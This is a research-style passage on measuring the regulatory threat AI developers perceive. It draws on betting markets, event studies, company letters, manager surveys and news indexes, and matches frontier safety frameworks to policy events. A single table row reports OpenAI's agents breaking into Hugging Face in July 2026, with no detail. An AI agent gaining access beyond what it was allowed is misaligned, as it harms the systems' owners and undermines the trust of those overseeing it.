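| California AI safety law in 2025 | 51%, later 47% | Probably the first half of 2025 | Newsom signed SB 53 in September |
| New York AI safety law in 2025 | 25%, later 24% | Probably the first half of 2025 | Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December |
| Federal AI safety law before 2027 | 30% | About 18 May 2026 | No such law by early December |
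| Federal AI safety law before 2027 | 23% | Undated | No such law by early December |

Some of these numbers reflect very little trading. Only 10 people had traded on the California question when it stood at 51%, and only 17 had by the time Manifold settled it in October 2025. The federal price fell seven points in one day to 23 cents, on a page showing $151.51 of trading. One person with a few hundred dollars could have caused that fall. The same question about 2025 drew $128,900 in trading over its lifetime, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, so its prices deserve more trust.

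The wording of these questions also makes the forecasts harder to interpret. The California question began by asking about any law on "AI safety or AI regulation" but then required the law to be mainly about safety. California passes several AI laws in most years, so a law of the first kind was almost certain, while one mainly about safety was much less certain. The federal question resolves yes if a law contains any one of several provisions, so multiplying a 30% chance of such a law by the cost of the strictest version would overstate the expected cost. A question on the 2025 moratorium would have needed similarly careful wording, because senators rewrote the proposal more than once and at one point cut it from ten years to five.

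A question about whether a bill will pass with a specific provision can be useful when paired with one about whether it will pass at all. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law with the "kill switch"* paid out only if the law kept its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Suppose the bill had a 40% chance of passing in any form and a 30% chance of passing with that requirement. The 10-point difference is the chance of a weaker law, which would probably cost developers less. With enough such pairs, a researcher could track a bill's expected cost as well as its odds of passing.

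These forecasters were mostly outsiders. A developer's lobbyists had talked to the governor's staff, and may have known weeks before the odds moved that he was leaning towards a veto. They may also have been too involved to judge the outcome well. Betting odds are a reasonable estimate of what a well-informed company could have believed, but an outsider couldn't tell if the company's own view differed.

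### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Suppose a legislature unexpectedly passes an AI bill one evening, after the stock market has closed. To find the effect on a developer's shares, a researcher would:

1. Estimate how the shares normally move with the market, using perhaps the 100 trading days before the vote. Suppose they move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market.
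2. Calculate the return to expect on each day after the vote, given what the market did.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a short period, usually a few days.
5. Compare the total with the shares' ordinary ups and downs.
6. Check that the company had no other important news on those days.

| | First day | Second day |
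|---|---|---|
| Market return | −0.5% | +1.0% |
| Expected return (1.2 × market) | −0.6% | +1.2% |
| Actual return | −2.6% | +0.7% |
| Abnormal return | −2.0% | −0.5% |

The total is −2.5%, or a loss of $2.5 billion for a company worth $100 billion. This loss is investors' estimate of the change in p × C. If betting odds on the law rose from 40% to 60% on the same news, investors were estimating its full cost at $12.5 billion ($2.5 billion ÷ 0.20).

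The result might still be due to chance. If the shares' abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, it varies by about 2.1 points over two days, so a fall of 2.5% is not unusual. Researchers therefore average over many companies.

### A climate vote and a dinner speech

Ilić and Mollet (2021), in *Voluntary corporate climate initiatives and regulatory threat*, studied the evening of Friday 26 June 2009, when the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have capped carbon emissions and made companies trade permits to emit. Only this vote ever raised the odds of such a system above 50% on the betting site Intrade.

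Ilić and Mollet compared the members of two voluntary programs. Companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange made binding promises to cut emissions, traded permits and had their results independently verified. Companies in Climate Leaders set goals with help from the EPA, and no independent party checked their results. Ilić and Mollet dropped companies that had other news at the time, which left 31 members of the exchange and 41 of Climate Leaders.

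Over the next two trading days, shares in the exchange's members rose 0.8% to 0.9% more than expected, depending on how the calculation adjusted for industry. Shares in Climate Leaders members showed no clear gain, so investors seem to have valued only the program that resembled the coming law. But the evidence is fairly weak, because there was no gain on the first day and, with the strictest adjustment for industry, chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in ten.

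When companies first joined the exchange, their share prices barely moved. An earlier study found that joining Climate Leaders lowered a company's share price by 1% to 1.5%. Ilić and Mollet infer that investors expected a permit market all along, and so did not mind paying for a program that prepared companies for one. That is a lot to infer from the lack of a reaction among just 20 companies.

Later events are at least as informative. The Senate abandoned the bill in July 2010, and the EPA ended Climate Leaders that September. In November the exchange announced that it would close its program because companies had lost interest in trading permits without a law. If the members had been preparing for a law, one would expect them to lose interest once the threat faded.

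In *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, Stango (2002) studied a sudden threat to cap credit card interest rates. On 11 November 1991, President George H. W. Bush said at a dinner that he would like the rates to come down. One business day later, the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest card issuers were charging 19.8%. The White House soon took back the remark, and by 19 November the cap looked unlikely to pass the House. By late April 1992, newspapers treated the threat as largely over.

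Shares in the largest issuers fell by more than 10% in the ten days after Bush spoke, although credit card loans were only about a tenth of most issuers' assets. The whole market fell by nearly 4%, and newspapers blamed the proposed cap for that too. Subtracting the market's fall would therefore remove part of the effect, so Stango also compared the shares' returns with their own average.

He then looked at what happened when issuers cut their rates. In normal times, a cut had little effect on the issuer's shares, and rivals' shares tended to fall. During the threat, the issuer's shares rose by more than 10% on average, and rivals' shares rose by 4% to 6%. The rivals that had lost most when the threat appeared also gained most from the cuts. Investors apparently believed that a cut by one issuer made a law affecting all of them less likely.

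Only three announcements fell within the threat period and could be separated from the initial shock, so the size of these gains is uncertain. Extending the period by one day to include cuts by Banc One makes the gains smaller and less significant.

Together, the two studies offer a way to tell whether a company is forestalling a law or preparing for it. Preparing improves the company's own position, so only its own shares should rise, as with the climate exchange. Forestalling also helps its rivals, so their shares should rise too, as with the credit card cuts. If Alphabet's shares had risen whenever OpenAI or Anthropic announced a safeguard while a bill was pending, that would be good evidence of forestalling.

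### Share prices and AI rules

A few studies have applied these methods to AI regulation. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, examined share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Shares in companies that combined a large EU presence with fast hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns than other companies' shares. The paper's explanation is that experience with EU rules helps a company cope with new ones. The AI Act may have been partly an advantage for these companies over their competitors, although higher relative returns don't show that the law would cost them nothing.

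Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni found much larger effects in their study of Italy's March 2023 ban on ChatGPT. According to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the ban than similar companies elsewhere in Europe. But these companies used AI rather than developing ChatGPT, and investors were reacting to a rule already in force.

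Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025 into four kinds of risk and tested whether companies whose shares moved with each kind of news earned different returns. Only "misinformation" news had a reliable effect, and at its peaks this news was mostly about policy, such as the AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments. Companies whose shares responded best to unexpected increases in this news earned about 0.5% a month more than those whose shares responded worst. Shen suggests that such news made policy clearer, which investors liked. If so, more news about regulation could go with less worry, the opposite of what we assume when we measure worry by counting articles. But Shen arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

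None of these studies measures the threat to a frontier developer, and doing so would be hard. In the SB 1047 example, which uses illustrative costs, the threat rose by $5 million when the bill passed its last Assembly committee. Alphabet was worth about $2 trillion at the time, so an ordinary 1% move in its share price changed its value by 4,000 times that amount. Even if a law would cost Alphabet $10 billion, a rise of ten percentage points in the odds of its passing would lower the company's value by only 0.05%.

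OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when they introduced their first safety frameworks. SpaceX, xAI's owner, listed its shares on the day of the June 2026 export controls, so there was no earlier trading from which to calculate a normal return.

Researchers can instead look at listed companies whose fortunes depend on AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that usually move with AI news with shares that don't. The gap between the two groups widened around model releases by developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher could repeat the comparison around votes on AI bills, but a rule that hurts one developer may help another. Microsoft, for example, might lose as an investor in OpenAI and gain as a competitor of Anthropic.

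Averaging over several developers wouldn't help much either, because the same news moves all their shares. In the climate study, correcting for an average correlation of only 0.02 between companies' abnormal returns lowered the main test statistic by about a fifth. With three developers and a correlation of 0.5, the same correction would halve the statistic. The large technology companies also make up a good part of the US market, so subtracting the market's return would remove some of the effect, as it could have with credit cards.

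### Statements, letters and emails

Stango found that the card issuers rarely admitted they were cutting rates because of the threat, although most newspaper articles made the connection. Companies have a reason not to admit that a threat worked, since doing so invites more threats.

AI developers have been more open about expecting regulation. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. This suggests that they thought regulation was possible at the time, but not how likely they thought it was, and White House officials had helped negotiate the text. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The framework was clearly a response to the law, but the law had already passed by then.

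An executive can give different impressions to different audiences. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to US senators that the government license AI. Eight days later, in London, he told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, and two days after that he wrote that it had no plans to leave. His estimate of the law's cost probably didn't change that much in two days. A threat to leave can be a bargaining position, and EU negotiators were still working on the text.

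Companies' letters on bills may also exaggerate the threat they perceive, but a researcher can check the letters against the companies' earlier promises. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI warned SB 1047 could drive businesses out of California, while Wiener, the bill's author, said it matched safety commitments OpenAI had already made. If Wiener was right, complying would have cost OpenAI little and its warning was exaggerated. But the bill also let the state sue over harm, which no voluntary commitment did, so OpenAI could have believed its warning.

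In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is one of the clearest dated examples of shaping, because the company was asking for existing voluntary steps to count towards a future law.

The table grades these sources by audience and by motive to mislead. The last row describes a kind of document that no developer has made public.

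| Source | Audience | Likely distortion | Value as evidence of perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's London remarks, May 2023 | Reporters and EU negotiators | Overstates cost | Low |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Officials and the public | Overstates willingness | Moderate for expecting some law, none for its odds |
| OpenAI's SB 1047 letter, August 2024 | The bill's author and the public | Overstates cost | Low for cost, high for the date of its concern |
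| Anthropic's SB 1047 letter, August 2024 | The governor and the public | Defends amendments it had requested | Moderate, because it admits to being uncertain |
| OpenAI's letter to Newsom, August 2025 | The governor and the public | Presents its own practice as sufficient | High for motive, low for the size of the threat |
| An internal forecast or compliance budget | Managers who have to act on it | Little, unless a department wants more money | High |

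People can be insincere in private messages too. In a May 2015 email, later made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman proposed an AI project to Musk and promised to "aggressively support all regulation". Musk was a possible funder who had publicly called for oversight of AI, so Altman had good reason to write that whether or not he meant it. The email also predates the first safety frameworks by eight years.

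Internal documents can reveal much more, as the tobacco industry's files show. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs*, used documents that litigation had forced companies to release. A 1991 Philip Morris memo listed ways to judge an industry program against youth smoking, and the first was "a reduction in legislation introduced and passed" that restricted sales and marketing. The memo, written for colleagues before the outcome was known, gives forestalling legislation as the program's purpose. No comparable document about an AI safeguard has emerged.

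Litigation may eventually make developers' internal documents public, but not a fair sample of them. Each side publishes the emails that help its case. Lawyers can often withhold legal advice, which may include a general counsel's estimate of what a bill would require, though courts give less protection to advice on lobbying. Witnesses in depositions testify under oath, but years later and after lawyers have prepared them. An ordinary budget request from the month before a vote would usually be better evidence than these emails or depositions.

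### Experiments and surveys

A researcher can also tell managers about a rule and measure how they respond. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) did this with more than a thousand US managers in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. An earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), describes the experiment in detail.

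The survey began in August 2019 and, after unsuitable responses were removed, included 1,245 managers at businesses with at least 50 employees. The businesses were in healthcare, retail and transport, so most were potential users of AI, not developers. Each manager read a short introduction and then one of five texts, chosen at random. The control text mentioned safety, bias, privacy and transparency but no law, so any difference between groups should come from the information about regulation. The managers then answered questions, including how many of their business processes would use AI in the following year (3.4 on average).

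| Text about regulation | Effect on planned uses of AI |
|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed federal law | A fall of 0.55, or about 16% |
| The approach of the industry's own regulator | A smaller fall that could be chance |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | A fall at least as large as for the proposed law |
| California's privacy law, due to take effect in 2020 | A fall, but clear only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms |

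All four texts made managers rate safety as more important. Those who read about the proposed federal law also set aside three percentage points more of their AI budget for strategy, and less for training staff and buying software. Planned use fell mainly among businesses with revenue below $10 million, which resemble frontier developers least.

The result for existing law is the most useful one for measuring threat. Reminding managers of laws that had applied to their businesses for years changed their plans, even though the laws' probability and cost stayed the same. Perceived threat evidently depends on attention as well as on the facts, which is one reason a hearing or a burst of news might affect a company even when the odds of a law don't change.

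The experiment shows that information about regulation can change what managers intend to do, but not how much threat anyone perceived in a given month. Suppose a text persuades its readers that a bill has a 40% chance of passing. Managers who had put the chance at 10% will change their plans a good deal, while those who had already put it at 40% won't change theirs, although they perceived four times as much threat to begin with. Staff at a frontier developer who follow every amendment would probably be in the second group, and an experiment on them might find no effect precisely because they already perceived the threat.

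Managers may also not carry out their stated plans. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* notes that the study measured intentions and not behaviour, so a manager who rated safety as "very important" may not have paid for any testing.

No published survey seems to have asked AI developers' staff how likely a particular bill was to pass. Surveys of people who build AI have mostly covered other topics. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) asked 51 experts, some of them from leading developers, what AI companies should do, and 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model. It did not ask which laws the experts expected.

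A study of EU AI start-ups gives a hint of what such a survey might find. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk under the AI Act, but nearly a third of the start-ups in the study thought their own systems would, according to the FII Institute, a Saudi-backed research foundation. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts systems and the other companies. Still, many start-ups may have expected costs that the law would never impose on them. If so, a measure based on the law's text would have understated the threat they perceived.

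A researcher could ask legal, policy and safety staff at each frontier developer, in confidence and every quarter, how likely a named bill was to become law and what it would cost the company. Comparing their answers with betting odds on the same dates would show whether outsiders' forecasts are a good substitute for the staff's own estimates. It is too late to do this for the first safety frameworks, because hindsight could distort what people remember expecting. For example, anyone asked today what they expected of SB 1047 in August 2024 already knows that Newsom vetoed it.

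## Whether the measures agree, and how to combine them

Every measure covered so far has flaws, so a change is more believable if several measures show it at once. For each year, the table below marks ten of them as up, flat or down from the year before. If the previous year's figure is missing, the comparison uses the latest earlier one, and a dash means there is no comparable figure. The first row is a judgement about whether presidents and agencies were moving towards regulation or away from it. The second covers only the chance of an EU law, which could not rise any further once the AI Act was in force.

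| Measure | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive policy | down | – | – | – | up | flat | down | mixed |
| Progress of the EU's AI Act | – | up | up | – | up | up | flat | flat |
| AI bills in Congress | – | – | – | – | up | up | – | – |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings | – | – | – | up | up | – | down | – |
| Federal AI regulations | – | – | – | – | – | up | flat | – |
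| State AI bills | – | – | – | – | – | up | up | up |
| State AI laws (first half only for 2026) | – | – | – | – | up | up | up | down |
| Companies warning investors about AI | – | – | – | – | up | up | – | – |
| Lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic | – | – | – | – | – | up | up | up |
| Public concern about AI | – | – | – | flat | up | flat | flat | flat |

The measures agree best in 2023, when all seven with a mark went up. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could explain most of those increases. In 2024, seven of nine went up. They disagreed in 2025, when three went up, three stayed flat and two went down. The table has only five marks for the four years before 2023, so it can't show whether the threat was already rising when companies began work on the first safety frameworks.

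### Three readings of 2025

President Trump turned federal policy against regulation in 2025, while the number of state bills and laws rose, as did lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest count of risk warnings ends in 2024, but Alphabet's and Meta's warnings had become more specific by early 2025.

Developers seemed worried about the states, which suggests that the threat had not simply fallen. OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium on state AI laws, and OpenAI tried to shape California's rules. Companies rarely spend political effort on a threat they consider negligible.

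A general rise in perceived threat doesn't fit well either. Most of the state bills had nothing to do with frontier developers, and the two companies' growth explains some of their lobbying. The chance of a costly federal safety law almost certainly fell.

The evidence best fits a threat that moved from Washington to the states, where California and New York both passed frontier laws that year. The shift seems to have lasted. Jones (2026) reports in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that nearly every state with a 2026 session considered AI legislation, and warns that inconsistent rules raise compliance costs. The publisher, a technology trade association, wants a single national approach, so it has a reason to stress the burden of state rules. But its argument still suggests that its members think those rules matter.

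A shift in the threat from federal to state law could have raised or lowered the total. Suppose that in January 2025 a developer saw a 10% chance of a federal law costing $200 million and a 40% chance of a state law costing $30 million. The expected cost was $20 million plus $12 million, or $32 million. By December the federal chance had dropped to 3% and the state law had passed, so the expected cost was $6 million plus $30 million, or $36 million. If the state law cost only $20 million, the total would have fallen from $28 million to $26 million. None of the measures in the table covers the cost of a law, so they can't show whether the total rose or fell.

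The subjects of state laws also changed. Brennen notes that only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, while 14 states passed such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared. Brennen thinks Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws may have influenced this shift, since it made an exception for child safety. The number of state laws can therefore stay about the same while the threat to a frontier developer changes a lot.

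### Convergent validity

Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same thing move together. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the idea in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), along with a second requirement, that a measure should correlate less with measures of other things. Correlation runs from −1, when two series always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they move exactly in step.

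Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, compared a newspaper index with the VIX, which measures how much investors expect share prices to vary. Their index counts articles about uncertainty over economic policy, and its correlation with the VIX is 0.58. When they replaced the policy words in their search with words about the stock market, the correlation rose to 0.73. Counting articles evidently can measure uncertainty, and the policy index differs from the VIX partly because it covers a different subject.

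A similar test for AI could compare the estimated chances that California's frontier AI bills would pass with betting odds on the bills and with news about AI products. If the estimates moved as closely with product news as with the odds, they would probably be measuring interest in AI rather than the threat of a law.

### Why everything about AI seems to correlate

Almost everything to do with AI has grown since 2022, and any two series that keep growing will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example:

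| Year | AI bills | Change | Restaurants where AI takes orders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 100 | – |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | 120 | +20 |
| 3 | 22 | +10 | 140 | +20 |
| 4 | 24 | +2 | 240 | +100 |
| 5 | 34 | +10 | 340 | +100 |

The correlation between bills and restaurants is 0.94, but the correlation between their yearly changes is zero. Bills jumped in years 3 and 5 and barely grew in two other years. In each pair of years, restaurants grew slowly in one year and quickly in the other.

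Real series have the same problem. Shen found that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. According to the San Francisco Fed's *AI Optimism and Uncertainty*, sentences mentioning AI in companies' earnings calls increased more than fivefold in the year after ChatGPT's release. Both series would correlate strongly with state AI bills. But over 30% of those earnings-call sentences were optimistic and only 10% pessimistic, so most of the growth in AI mentions on the calls had little to do with fear of regulation.

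Shen avoids the problem by testing only the unexpected part of each day's news. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (Landowska, 2026) compares monthly changes in a Polish index with changes in the US and global ones, and finds correlations of 0.26 and 0.25. Those are plausible for different economies affected by some of the same world events. For counts that have grown severalfold, like state AI bills, percentage changes work better than absolute ones, because 100 extra bills were a much larger proportional increase in 2023 than in 2025.

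Comparing changes has drawbacks too. Random error makes up a larger share of a change than of a level, and some measures react later than others, so a rise in bills may need to be compared with lobbying in the next quarter. Yearly data also give only three changes between 2023 and 2026, and with three points, two unrelated series would show a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 more than a quarter of the time. Monthly figures would help, but they exist only for bills, betting odds and news.

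Comparing changes does not remove the effect of a single shock either. ChatGPT probably increased both the number of hearings and public concern in 2023, so their changes that year would correlate even if neither affected what companies expected. Researchers should check whether their results hold when they exclude 2023.

### How Baker, Bloom and Davis built their index

The Economic Policy Uncertainty index is a good model for an AI index because its method is simple and Baker and colleagues checked it against human judgement. They built the US version in five steps:

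1. Each month, count the articles in ten leading newspapers that contain a word from each of three groups: "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House".
2. Divide by the total number of articles each newspaper published that month.
3. Divide each newspaper's series by its standard deviation, which measures how much it usually varies. This stops the most erratic newspapers from dominating.
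4. Average the ten newspapers.
5. Rescale the result so that its average from 1985 to 2009 is 100.

Suppose 0.6% of one newspaper's articles match in a given month, with a standard deviation of 0.2%, and another newspaper's figures are 1% and 0.5%. Dividing each share by its standard deviation gives standardised values of 3 and 2, which average 2.5. If the average in the base years was 2, the index for that month is 125.

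To check the search terms, teams of students used a 65-page guide to read and classify 12,009 articles published between 1900 and 2012. About a quarter of the articles went to more than one reader. Baker and colleagues then tried around 32,000 combinations of policy terms and chose the one with the lowest combined rate of missed articles and false matches. Adding "tax", for example, would have found more relevant articles but also too many irrelevant ones, such as a report on taxable bonds. In quarterly data from 1985 to 2012, an index based on the readers' judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated index.

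The readers also found that only 5% of the articles about policy uncertainty were mainly about a decline in it. This bias would matter a great deal for AI. When a governor vetoes an AI bill, newspapers publish many articles about AI regulation, so a simple count would rise just as the threat fell. Readers of AI articles should therefore record whether the news made a binding rule more or less likely.

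*The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes 2026) applies the method to AI, using 20 news outlets. The index rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-4 (March 2023), when Biden signed his executive order on AI (October 2023), and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model (January 2025). Two of these events were product launches. The index covers economic uncertainty about AI in general, including jobs and wages, so it can't be used to measure regulatory threat. Reyes also read 120 articles, but only to check that the software had separated and labelled them correctly, which is a much weaker test than checking what they were about.

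### Building an index of threat

An index of regulatory threat would need sources other than newspapers, and it should keep different kinds of evidence apart:

| Score | Possible components |
|---|---|
| Probability of a binding rule | Bills weighted by stage, betting odds, commitments from people who can bring a bill to a vote or sign it |
| Cost to a company | The text of each bill, the company's letters about it, specific warnings in its filings |
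| Attention | Hearings, news coverage, polls |

The probability and cost scores should each come in three versions, for the federal government, the states and the EU.

Baker and colleagues could average their components because each of the ten newspapers was a measure of the same thing. The threat from a rule, however, is its probability multiplied by its cost. A 5% chance of a rule that would cost $1 billion is a threat of $50 million, while an 80% chance of one that would cost $20 million is a threat of $16 million. On a scale from 1 to 10, the first rule might score 1 for probability and 10 for cost, and the second 9 and 2. Both average 5.5, although the first threat is about three times as large.

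Components that do measure the same thing still need weights. Equal weights are a reasonable start, but if three of five components count activity in the states, the states get 60% of the weight, intended or not. Principal component analysis sets weights to capture as much of the components' shared movement as possible. For AI, that shared movement would mostly reflect the growth of the industry. A researcher should publish results under several sets of weights so that readers can see whether the conclusions depend on them.

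### Checking words against spending

Another way to check a text-based measure is to compare it with what companies spend. In *Measuring Regulation*, Simkovic and Zhang (2019) compared a count of restrictive words in federal regulations, such as "shall" and "must", with the share of an industry's labour costs that goes to regulation-related work. Their simplest example is an industry with two workers, who earn $20 and $40 an hour. If a quarter of the higher-paid worker's job concerns regulation, the share is $10 out of $60, or about 17%.

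The Energy Policy Act of 2005 loosened environmental rules for oil and gas producers. Over the next three years, the producers cut their spending on regulation-related work by $56 million, while industries that buy oil and gas raised theirs by $40 million. The count of restrictive words for oil and gas rose, even though the law had loosened the rules. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 brought stricter rules, the producers' spending rose by $212 million in four years. The word count also rose, but no faster than in the comparison industries.

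Industries that lobbied more also spent more on compliance, but Simkovic and Zhang found no clear relationship between the two over time within the same industry. This is another reason to doubt that a rise in OpenAI's lobbying shows when the regulatory threat to the company increased.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) extended the method to individual firms and used 14 million job advertisements to compare how much regulatory skill firms of different sizes ask for. Job advertisements would also suit a study of AI developers, because their dates show when a developer began recruiting. A developer that recruits compliance staff a year before a law applies has already started spending money on compliance.

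A measure based on recruitment would still miss an early threat, since companies seldom hire compliance staff for a law that may never pass. It could also mistake safeguards for regulatory threat. Simkovic and Zhang used "safety" as one of the words to identify regulation-related work, so an AI developer's safety researchers could count as compliance staff even if no law required their work.

### One index or many scores

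A single index has several advantages. Errors that affect only one source partly cancel out, and a researcher who commits to an index in advance can't try ten measures and report the one that fits best. An index is also easy to use, which helps explain why Bloomberg and Reuters carry the one by Baker and colleagues.

For AI, though, a single index would hide too much. Suppose that in 2025 the federal policy measure fell by 1.5 standard deviations and hearings by 0.5, state bills and lobbying each rose by 1, and public concern stayed the same. An equally weighted index would show no change, even though the main source of the threat had moved from Washington to the states.

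It would also give every company the same score. In *Measuring the Cost of Regulation*, Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang (2026) scored companies individually, using earnings calls to estimate each one's exposure to regulation. The scores helped explain which shares rose and fell around the 2016 presidential election. Companies with higher exposure tended to have slower growth and lower profits, though this mostly did not hold for larger firms. The method would work for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but OpenAI and Anthropic held no earnings calls, so their scores would have to come from bills, letters and other records.

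The better option is to score each company every month and state a range. For a developer in late August 2024, a researcher might put the chance of SB 1047 becoming law at 20% to 50% and its cost to the developer at $30 million to $150 million. Multiplying the two puts the threat between $6 million and $75 million. After the September veto, the chance of another law as strict might be 5% to 15%, so with the same cost range the threat would be between $1.5 million and $22.5 million.

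The threat fell between August and October even though these two ranges overlap, because the unknown cost is the same in both months and the highest chance in October is below the lowest in August. Researchers should therefore state a range for each change as well as for each level, since the direction of a change can be clear even if its size is uncertain.

Several people should score each month independently, using only documents that existed at the time, and the differences between their scores would give a first estimate of the range. The range would have to be wider than those differences suggest, because all the scorers would lack the same private information. Scoring six developers over the 96 months from 2019 to 2026, with a probability and a cost for each of three jurisdictions, would take 3,456 estimates, although most could stay the same until something happened. Few of the measures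 have any data for 2019 to 2022, so some of those months may be better left blank.

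## Matching the measures to the dates of safeguards

A monthly score of the threat each developer perceived is useful only if researchers can compare it with what the developer did and when. They therefore also need the dates of each developer's safeguards, which are harder to establish than they seem.

### Four dates for one safeguard

A company decides on a safeguard, announces it, puts it into effect and perhaps revises it later. Months can pass between these steps. Any test of the company's motive has to use the date of the decision, because later events can't have caused it. Companies almost never publish that date.

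OpenAI announced on 26 October 2023 that a new team would write a safety framework, and it published its first one on 18 December. President Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act earlier in December, so both events look like possible causes only if the framework is dated by its publication. OpenAI may still have been expecting Biden's order when it made the announcement, since the White House had said in July that one was coming. The threat must therefore also be dated carefully, from when a company could first have known about it.

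Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on 17 May 2024, the day after SB 1047 left its last committee in the California Senate. The AI summit in Seoul four days later is a likelier reason for the timing, since a safety framework takes more than a day to write. A researcher who matched the framework to the bill by date would mistake it for a fast response. The lab aimed to put the framework into effect by early 2025, more than six months after announcing it.

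Since the decision date is usually unknown, a researcher can use a range of possible dates. The latest is the first public sign of the plan. The earliest depends on how long the safeguard takes to prepare, perhaps three to six months for a framework. If the threat was high in two months of a four-month range, the safeguard counts as half a match.

A few more rules help to avoid mistakes:

- Take dates from the companies' own documents, and keep archived copies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the date 13 November 2026, three days before OpenAI's announcement of the same work, and the two sides must have negotiated the terms earlier still.
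- Separate first versions from revisions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that "published or updated" frameworks in 2025, which doesn't show how many were new.
- Check descriptions of a group against each member. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe 12 companies as publishing frameworks after the Seoul summit, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published first versions before it.
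- Give the dating to someone who hasn't seen the threat scores.

### The main safeguards, 2023 to 2026

The table gives the first public date of each safeguard. Dates for the 2023 commitments come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, and those for several later framework versions come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The last column lists events that may have caused a safeguard, as well as events that someone matching dates carelessly could mistake for the cause.

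| First public date | Safeguard | Events close by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments to the White House | ChatGPT is eight months old |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies make the commitments | Senators announce a framework for AI law |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first safety framework | The UK is preparing its November summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
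| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | SB 1047 leaves its last Senate committee |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | The California Senate passes SB 1047 |
| February 2025 | First frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft, and a draft from xAI | Paris summit; Trump has just revoked Biden's order |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework | States are considering hundreds of AI bills |
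| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic adds stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 | The House passes a moratorium on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's third version | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's third version | SB 53 has been in force since January |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
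| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Developers have disclosed several security incidents |
| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic says embedded evaluators have started | The midterm elections are under three weeks away |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI names four embedded assessors | Democrats have gained in state elections |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with some of the access its employees have. Apple joined the White House commitments in July 2024.

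There are four ways to match these dates to a threat score, from weakest to strongest: checking whether the two coincide in time, whether the threat rises before safeguards appear, whether more exposed companies differ from less exposed ones, and whether safeguards weaken when the threat falls.

### Coincidence and luck

Suppose the threat was high in half of the months studied, and 8 of 12 safeguards fall in those months. Luck alone often produces a match that good. If the safeguards are independent and equally likely to fall in any month, the chance that 8 or more of them land in high-threat months is

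(495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 19%

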